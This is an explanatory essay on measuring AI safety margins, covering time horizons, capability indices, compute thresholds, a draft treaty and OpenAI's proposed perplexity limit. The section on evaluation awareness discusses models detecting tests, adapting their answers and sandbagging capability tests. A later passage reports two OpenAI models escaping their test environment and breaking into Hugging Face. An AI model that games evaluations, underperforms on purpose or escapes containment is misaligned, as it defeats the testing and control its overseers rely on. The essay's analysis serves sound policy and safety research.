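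Errors in the human times also make a model's horizon uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon, which is what a safety margin depends on.

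The formula used earlier for Anthropic's buffer roughly estimates the consequences. The table is based on the assumptions that the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale and that a model's estimated horizon is exactly half the failure point.

| Errors included | Typical error | Chance that the model is already past the failure point | Safety factor needed to cut that chance to 1 in 1,000 |
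|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, as for Mythos Preview | 1.6-fold | 7% | 4.4 |
| Sampling error plus error in the human times | 2.6-fold | 23% | 19 |

The second row applies if the 40 hours comes from someone's judgment about real work. It is too pessimistic if testers locate the failure point using the same tasks and human completion times, because an error common to the test score and the failure point cancels out.

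METR has since tried to extend the range. In a November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

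Longer tasks restore some headroom but require much more human testing time. METR usually has about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours, would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human testing time behind the original study. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the testers will need many such tasks and will soon have to replace them.

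### Which success rate and whose hours

METR's choice of a 50 percent success rate is better suited to statistics than to safety. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five, β in the formula is about 0.86. A model with a horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success would then have a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80 percent, less than five minutes at 99 percent, and about 205 hours at 10 percent. These are extrapolations, and METR considers its data too limited to measure very high success rates.

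An employer who wants dependable work cares about the short horizons, but someone trying to break into a computer network may care about the long ones, because an attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once.

However, retrying helps less than the formula suggests, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently at a given task. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60 percent of model-task pairs would show the same result every time if attempts were independent, but the actual figure was 83 percent.

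The number of hours a task takes depends on who does it. When METR tested people on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take a maintainer between one and three. Anyone setting a threshold in hours would have to specify whose hours they are and also the kind of work, since nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. A horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has established the horizon at which any particular danger begins.

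### Capabilities indices

Other researchers combine scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into one number. The best known is the research institute Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which METR charted in its November assessment of research speed at the company.

An index has to compare models that took different tests. Exam boards have the same difficulty when students answer different questions, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. For the ECI the equation is

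score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability is 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 percent. Epoch AI starts with a large, incomplete table of scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce it.

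The equation contains only differences, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing. Stretching the scale also changes nothing if the discriminations shrink to match. The scale therefore has to be set by convention, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. They came out about 14 months apart, so a point corresponds to roughly three weeks of progress at the average pace of that period.

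In the equation, each additional point also multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, which differs between benchmarks. But the index's zero is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one that scores 130. A safety factor that divides one score by another would therefore be meaningless, and only a difference in points could serve as a margin.

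Even a difference between two scores has to be fairly large to exceed the error. In Epoch AI's scores for models up to late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). The intervals mostly overlap, and GPT-5.2's is eight points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress.

The index also has no failure point. No one has tied an ECI score to a dangerous ability, and an average over many benchmarks can stay level while a model improves at the one thing that makes it dangerous. Converting index scores into time horizons is one way to give them meaning. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how their own models performed in real work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal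 figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong, because real research is much messier than a benchmark. But a threshold set in benchmark hours and applied to hours of real work, or the reverse, could be off by more than any plausible safety factor.

### Lewis's argument that capability has no good scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these measures can show how much better one model is than another. A test score is at least two steps away from what people care about. It reflects an ability to answer a certain kind of question, and that ability is related in some unknown way to capability in the world. A model that scores higher is probably better, but the size of the gap is not meaningful. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics,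 but it doesn't follow that they are 50 percent better.

Lewis objects that the ECI's spacing between models comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. A straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark data about equally well (it explains 86.8 percent of the variation, against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve) and would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. A more serious one is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. Benchmarks from 2024 onward discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test step-by-step reasoning, at which the new models of 2024 were especially good. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, with a trend two to three times as fast among reasoning models. Lewis suspects that part of this acceleration came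 from the change in the tests, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

Time horizons have a real unit, but Lewis finds it absurd to treat them as proportional to capability. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. If capability were proportional to these numbers, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in hours. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points of tasks solved. A twofold margin in hours is therefore the same as a margin of about 6 points in test score, and how safe it sounds depends only on the choice of scale.

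The best answer to the statistical part of this argument comes from Nguyen and Fithian, though they were not replying to Lewis. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of that relationship and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did. This suggests that statisticians can find and correct distortions in the scale, at least where they have tasks.

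This deals with only the first of Lewis's two steps. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent the ability of interest, and they see no reason to expect the relationship to hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. A safety margin for future models would lie beyond that maximum.

A safety margin doesn't need everything that Lewis shows to be missing. Suppose that testers are 97.5 percent confident that a model's horizon is below 55 hours, and that danger begins at 100 hours. They can then be at least that confident that the model is below the danger point, and this holds on any scale that preserves order. Developers could state a margin as the probability that a model has crossed the danger line, or as the expected time until it does, without claiming to know how large differences in capability are. They would still need to know where the line is. Lewis recommends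 replacing general capability with specific questions, such as whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, and looking at concrete evidence such as incidents and insurance premiums. He also leaves open whether measurement will improve. Early thermometers disagreed too, because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists took a long time to develop a scale that didn't depend on the liquid.

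### The elicitation gap

All these measures record what testers managed to get a model to do. Someone with better prompts, better tools or a little extra training may get it to do more. This difference, called the elicitation gap, mostly makes models look less dangerous than they are, whereas ordinary measurement error can go in either direction.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made the classic estimate in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques such as web browsing, improved prompting and programs that let a model work in several steps. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. By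 that measure, a single technique discovered after a test could have used up most or all of Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

The figures come from older models and benchmarks, and developers now build many of these techniques into their products before testing those products. At Anthropic's more recent estimate of a threefold gain per year, improvements after pretraining would use up a sixfold buffer in about 20 months, even if no one trained a larger model. Neither number gives the gap for a particular model today, because that gap depends on how hard the testers tried and how much an attacker could spend.

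In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR advised evaluators to look into why a model failed and to separate real limits from spurious failures, such as those caused by a badly designed tool. METR also advised adding a safety margin for later enhancements. In its current procedure, testers first adapt the software around the model on a small practice set, then run six attempts at each task in a larger set and check whether the model had a large enough text budget. They also look for cases in which the model cheated, since those would make it appear more able than it is. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

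Results also depend on how much computation a model may use while answering. Epoch AI's scores are for particular settings, such as GPT-5.2 at its highest effort. A margin based on a lower-effort setting would protect only against people who use that setting.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also detect that it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks a rule when nobody seems to be watching. OpenAI has observed the same tendency. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*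 (2026) reports that a model that notices a test may give the answer it thinks the evaluators expect.

Behavioral tests can lose most of their evidence if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 scenarios and never misbehaves. If it acted in each one as it would in normal use, testers could be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 percent of such situations. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of them, and testers can learn nothing from those runs about how it behaves when it doesn't. From the remaining 40, they could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent, a limit more than twenty times as high.

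That is the worst case. AISI's figure counts how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was convinced of it or acted differently because of it. A model might behave equally well either way. But the 40 apparently unsuspecting runs may include some where the model had a suspicion but didn't write it down, a growing concern as models do more of their reasoning out of sight.

Tests of ability hold up better, because recognizing a test does not let a model solve a problem that is beyond it. Unless the model cheats, a high score still demonstrates a real ability. Low scores are less reliable, because a model that wanted to avoid restrictions could deliberately fail the tasks that trigger them, which evaluators call sandbagging. It would then appear further from danger than it is. Testers can train the model further on similar tasks, which makes it harder to hold back, or investigate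 results that are oddly poor for a model of its general level. But an allowance based on Davidson and colleagues' estimates would not necessarily cover sandbagging, because those estimates describe the gains from better techniques in a model that is already trying.

More realistic tests would help with both problems, since inconsistent data or implausible tool responses can reveal that a scenario is a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and it has AI agents search for misbehavior. Monitoring real work can reveal conduct that a staged test would miss, but it doesn't produce a score that a developer could use to calculate a safety margin.

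## Training compute limits

A model can't change how much computation went into its training by behaving differently in a test. Developers also know this figure before the model exists, unlike a test score. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have therefore used a count of arithmetic operations to define the AI models that worry them most. Neither law forbids exceeding that count, but a draft international agreement from November 2025 would. A fixed limit on compute permits more capable models every year, a problem that the laws could leave aside but the drafters of the agreement had to deal with.

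### How developers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the basic calculation for training compute. Nvidia's A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the total for a training run. At full speed, 1,000 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would take about a year to perform 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

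Developers can also estimate the total from the design of a language model, with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training, so it knows in advance whether the model will exceed a legal compute threshold.

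Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or code. Heim and Koessler add that compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. They also consider the measure hard to cheat, because a developer that trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model. Unlike a capabilities index, compute has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one model used twice as much as another.

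There is no standard method for counting training compute, but Heim and Koessler doubt that the details matter much, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 percent error amounts to about seven weeks of growth. The choice of which training stages to count matters more. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the known laws relating compute to performance describe that stage and because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. The EU and California also count later training, which now looks like the better choice, since developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning since 2024 to teach models to reason.

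### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set similar duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

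California's SB 53 adopted the American figure. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes its definition of a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model counts as a "large frontier developer" if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every year, starting by January 2027, the department must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it, and both criteria favor compute over test scores. New York and Illinois have since passed comparable laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

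These thresholds determine which duties a developer has, not the point at which a system fails. A developer may train a model with 10^27 operations in either jurisdiction if it fulfills those duties. The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which is tolerable for two reporting rules but would be alarming for two estimates of the load at which the same bridge collapses. Training a model with half of 10^26 operations reduces the developer's obligations under California law but doesn't give the model a safety factor of 2.

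A law can also cover the right models without covering what they do. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this triggered no disclosure rule. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Compute suits such a rule because a developer can identify the relevant training runs in advance. In November, a state review recommended independent testing at every stage of training and development, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*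 (Governor of California, 2026).

### A draft treaty with a real cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe before they build it. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt its development, possibly for decades. The treaty regulates new training runs by size:

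| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It is also lower than the training compute of models already in wide use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute.

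Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous abilities, and a cap set too high could lead to enormous harm. They also expected algorithms and data to improve before any treaty took effect, so a model trained with 10^24 operations would by then be more capable, potentially much more capable, than one trained with the same compute in 2025.

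This is how a cautious engineer might treat a material that nobody has tested to breaking. Existing models provide a lower bound on the failure point. DeepSeek-R1 used four times the compute allowed by the proposed cap and was not a superintelligence, so the failure point with the methods of its day was higher than that. Larger models of the same period raise the bound further. But nobody has an upper bound, so the real safety factor could be 10 or 10,000.

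To enforce the cap, the coalition would track AI chips, which are expensive, specialized and made by only a few companies. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, an unmonitored group with 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the cap of 10^24.

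If the treaty capped only compute, models could still improve through better algorithms and software. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions would at first cover certain kinds of machine-learning research and might later expand. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The research restrictions would be harder to enforce than the compute cap, because developing a better algorithm doesn't require a factory or a supply chain that inspectors could trace.

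Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but that AI advances could make it less effective.

### How a fixed cap loses its margin

Better algorithms lower the failure point, which here is the amount of training compute that produces a dangerous ability. If an ability takes 10^25 operations with today's methods, it will take fewer with next year's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

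Suppose that danger begins at 10^25 operations and a government sets the cap at 10^24, for a safety factor of 10. After t years,

safety factor = 10 ÷ 6^t

The factor falls to 1.7 after one year and to 1 after about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years), even though nobody has broken or changed the rule. To keep the factor at 10, the government would have to cut the cap sixfold each year, to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two.

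| Yearly gain from better algorithms | A tenfold margin lasts | Cap needed after one year to keep the margin | Time until the cap must fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Anthropic's average for 2018 to 2024) | 27 months | 3.6 × 10^23 | 54 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 31 months |
| 36-fold (twice that rate of progress) | 8 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 15 months |

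As the last column shows, a shrinking cap would become very hard to enforce once it fell to 10^22 operations. At that point, 16 chips could exceed the cap in little more than two weeks, and the draft treaty would let anyone own 16 chips without supervision. The coalition would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips or accept a smaller margin. This is the strongest reason to restrict research as well as compute, even though a research restriction would be hard to enforce.

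A cap might slow the erosion of the margin, because researchers find many improvements through large experiments that they could no longer run. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so a gain that is sixfold at the frontier might be smaller at 10^24 operations. Automated research would speed up the erosion. The table's three estimates of how long the margin lasts differ by more than a factor of three, and a government would have to choose among such estimates every time it revised the cap.

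### Hooker's critique and the defense of a first filter

The thresholds in current laws become outdated for the same reason. The computer scientist Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and describes several ways around them. A developer can use a strong model to train a smaller one with comparable abilities (distillation), fine-tune an existing model at little cost, or let a model compute for longer when it answers.

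Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risk. They think it should serve as an initial filter that alerts the government to a model and makes the developer examine it. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some precautions at the threshold, as long as they could lift them if the model turned out to be harmless. Estimated risk, measured capabilities and effective compute are better proxies, but they are harder to measure, and a filter has to work early in a model's life.

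A filter doesn't have to follow algorithmic progress as closely as a cap does. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower the threshold as methods improve, but also to raise it, because regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly safe and smaller companies may start to cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, which could overwhelm regulators. A government that wanted to keep a constant safety margin could not raise the threshold merely because too many developers had reached it.

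Experts still disagree about compute thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in the fall of 2024. Some liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and verify, while others expected companies to game them. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Heim and Koessler agree, so the survey is better evidence against treating compute as a safety factor than against using it as a filter.

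Letting models compute for longer when they answer has become much more important since 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make limits on training compute ineffective, because a model trained below a threshold could match one trained above it. However, a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation, and raising the point at which extra computation stops helping takes substantial research. The paper also reproduces a chart in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

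Adding this computation to the legal count would not solve the problem. A language model uses roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand times as much computation would be 2 × 10^18 operations, which is one fifty-millionth of California's threshold. A single user could therefore get a much more capable system without noticeably changing the total. Adding up the computation for all users would also fail, because a harmless but popular model would eventually cross any threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the threshold would have to depend on how people use a model, which a developer cannot know before training.

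### Claude models below the threshold

Even as a filter, the threshold of 10^26 operations has started to miss important models. Soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that the threshold did not capture DeepSeek's latest models. US government tests had found these models far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of a model, and jailbreaking, in which an attacker uses prompts to bypass its rules.

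The more serious case came from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, whose chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on December 4, 2026 in response to OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's main disclosure about compute, which is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 operations. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less" and notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

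On that count, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough, and Kaplan's statement does not rule out that its largest models used more. But another company could match some of the best models of 2026 without crossing 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier developer. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, although "considerably less" is too vague to be sure.

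This supports Hooker's prediction about fixed numbers more than it refutes Heim and Koessler's case for a filter. A filter can safely flag harmless models, since a closer look will clear them, but nobody takes a closer look at the models it misses. California could lower its threshold at the first annual review, though the law would then cover more developers. It could also add a test of capability, as Heim and Koessler recommended doing once compute became a worse guide to risk.

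backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying compute, since these assume that projects too small to monitor will stay far behind the frontier. A commenter on the same forum page objected that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that the strongest Claude models had used more than 10^26 operations. MIRI's cap would still rule out training runs anywhere near that size. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take only 10^24 after about 31 months, in the middle of 2029.

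### A cap on the share of compute for research

Limits on single training runs also don't cover most of what AI companies do with their chips. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million, or about 1 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest can go into experiments that produce better algorithms, and no training threshold limits those experiments.

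*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have a company cap the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research and move the rest to serving customers, safety research and other uses. Capabilities research includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and any internal use of AI that helps with these. In the proposal's example, capabilities research falls from about 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

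Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, then after about 13 months 15 percent of it equals 66 percent of the starting total. This is only a plausibility check, because progress doesn't depend on compute alone, but it shows why a fixed percentage causes a delay without setting a maximum amount of compute. The cap slows a company's approach to danger but includes no estimate of where danger begins.

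The share is also harder to measure than a single training run. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, publish the totals and let an outside auditor verify them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed publishing its own allocation. Classification is the weak point, because much safety research also makes models more capable. A company under pressure could label its work in its own favor, or rent chips elsewhere. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the proposal's website that the basic auditing method could not withstand such pressure, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's compute, a reported share of 15 percent could really be 21 percent.

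Larsen and Dean published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more durable arrangement in place. MIRI's treaty is one of the two they suggest.

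## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

A cap on training compute loses its margin as developers learn to get more out of the same number of operations. A cap on what pretraining achieves would avoid this problem, since better algorithms and bigger computers would both bring a model closer to the cap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a cap on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It would be based mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so a model approaches the limit as its loss falls. Twelve days later Kaplan replied for Anthropic with figures that are strong evidence against using loss alone, because a loss limit could have stopped one of OpenAI's weaker models while allowing a stronger one.

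### How developers calculate loss

A base model, meaning a model that has finished pretraining but has had no later training, reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Evaluators show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

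loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens. The average is called the cross-entropy loss. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.24. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

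Good prediction also allows good compression, because a likely token needs only a short code. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the bits needed per token. At a loss of 0.90, a million tokens take about 1.30 million bits, and at 0.70 they take about 1.01 million.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.01 in another. It gets one of the two right, and its average loss is 2.36. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 both times but gives a wrong token a higher one. It gets both wrong, yet its average loss is only 1.20, because confident mistakes raise the loss so much.

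### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If he is right, progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. Loss would measure that progress whether people or AI systems did the research, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about automated AI development.

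OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes in full the single paragraph at the core of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's main methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well, and models to recognize more often when they are being tested or trained.

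He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and probe their safety cases before anyone uses them. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. An industry standard would specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, and later limits would follow.

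The proposal resembles a safety factor, with the model's loss as the load and the developers' ability to monitor the model as the strength. But the two have no common unit, so nobody can divide one by the other, and nobody has worked out how good a monitor has to be for a model at a loss of 0.70. The window comes from extrapolating recent progress. It happens to include the loss at which perplexity equals 2 (ln 2 is 0.693), where a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, but that arithmetic is no reason to think a model becomes dangerous there.

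Pachocki also left much of the limit open. His paragraph does not say that the first limit should be 0.70, and three OpenAI employees who defended the post said it wasn't a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that it doesn't say who would judge compliance. They also list the four weaknesses that Pachocki names himself:

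- Developers' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that would tell anyone what to do.
- It leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows its floor.

Some text is unpredictable for any reader, so the lowest possible loss, or floor, is above zero. Its value is unknown, and the safety factor depends on it. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a model's loss is 0.77. Dividing the raw figures gives a factor of 1.1. If the floor is 0.50, the model is 0.27 above it and the limit is 0.20 above it, so the factor is 1.35. If the floor is 0.65, the factor is 2.4. Until someone finds the floor, developers could state a margin in loss only as a difference.

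### The faster fall since early 2026

A margin stated as a difference also shrinks at a rate that can change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A margin of 0.05 would last 27 months at the earlier rate and less than four months at the later one.

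The size of the break depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The cause is also disputed, and a developer planning around a limit would need to know it because the explanations imply different future rates.

The most mundane explanation is a backlog. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, which almost coincides with METR's breakpoint. OpenAI could then have used computing power it already had for a few larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true,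 but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

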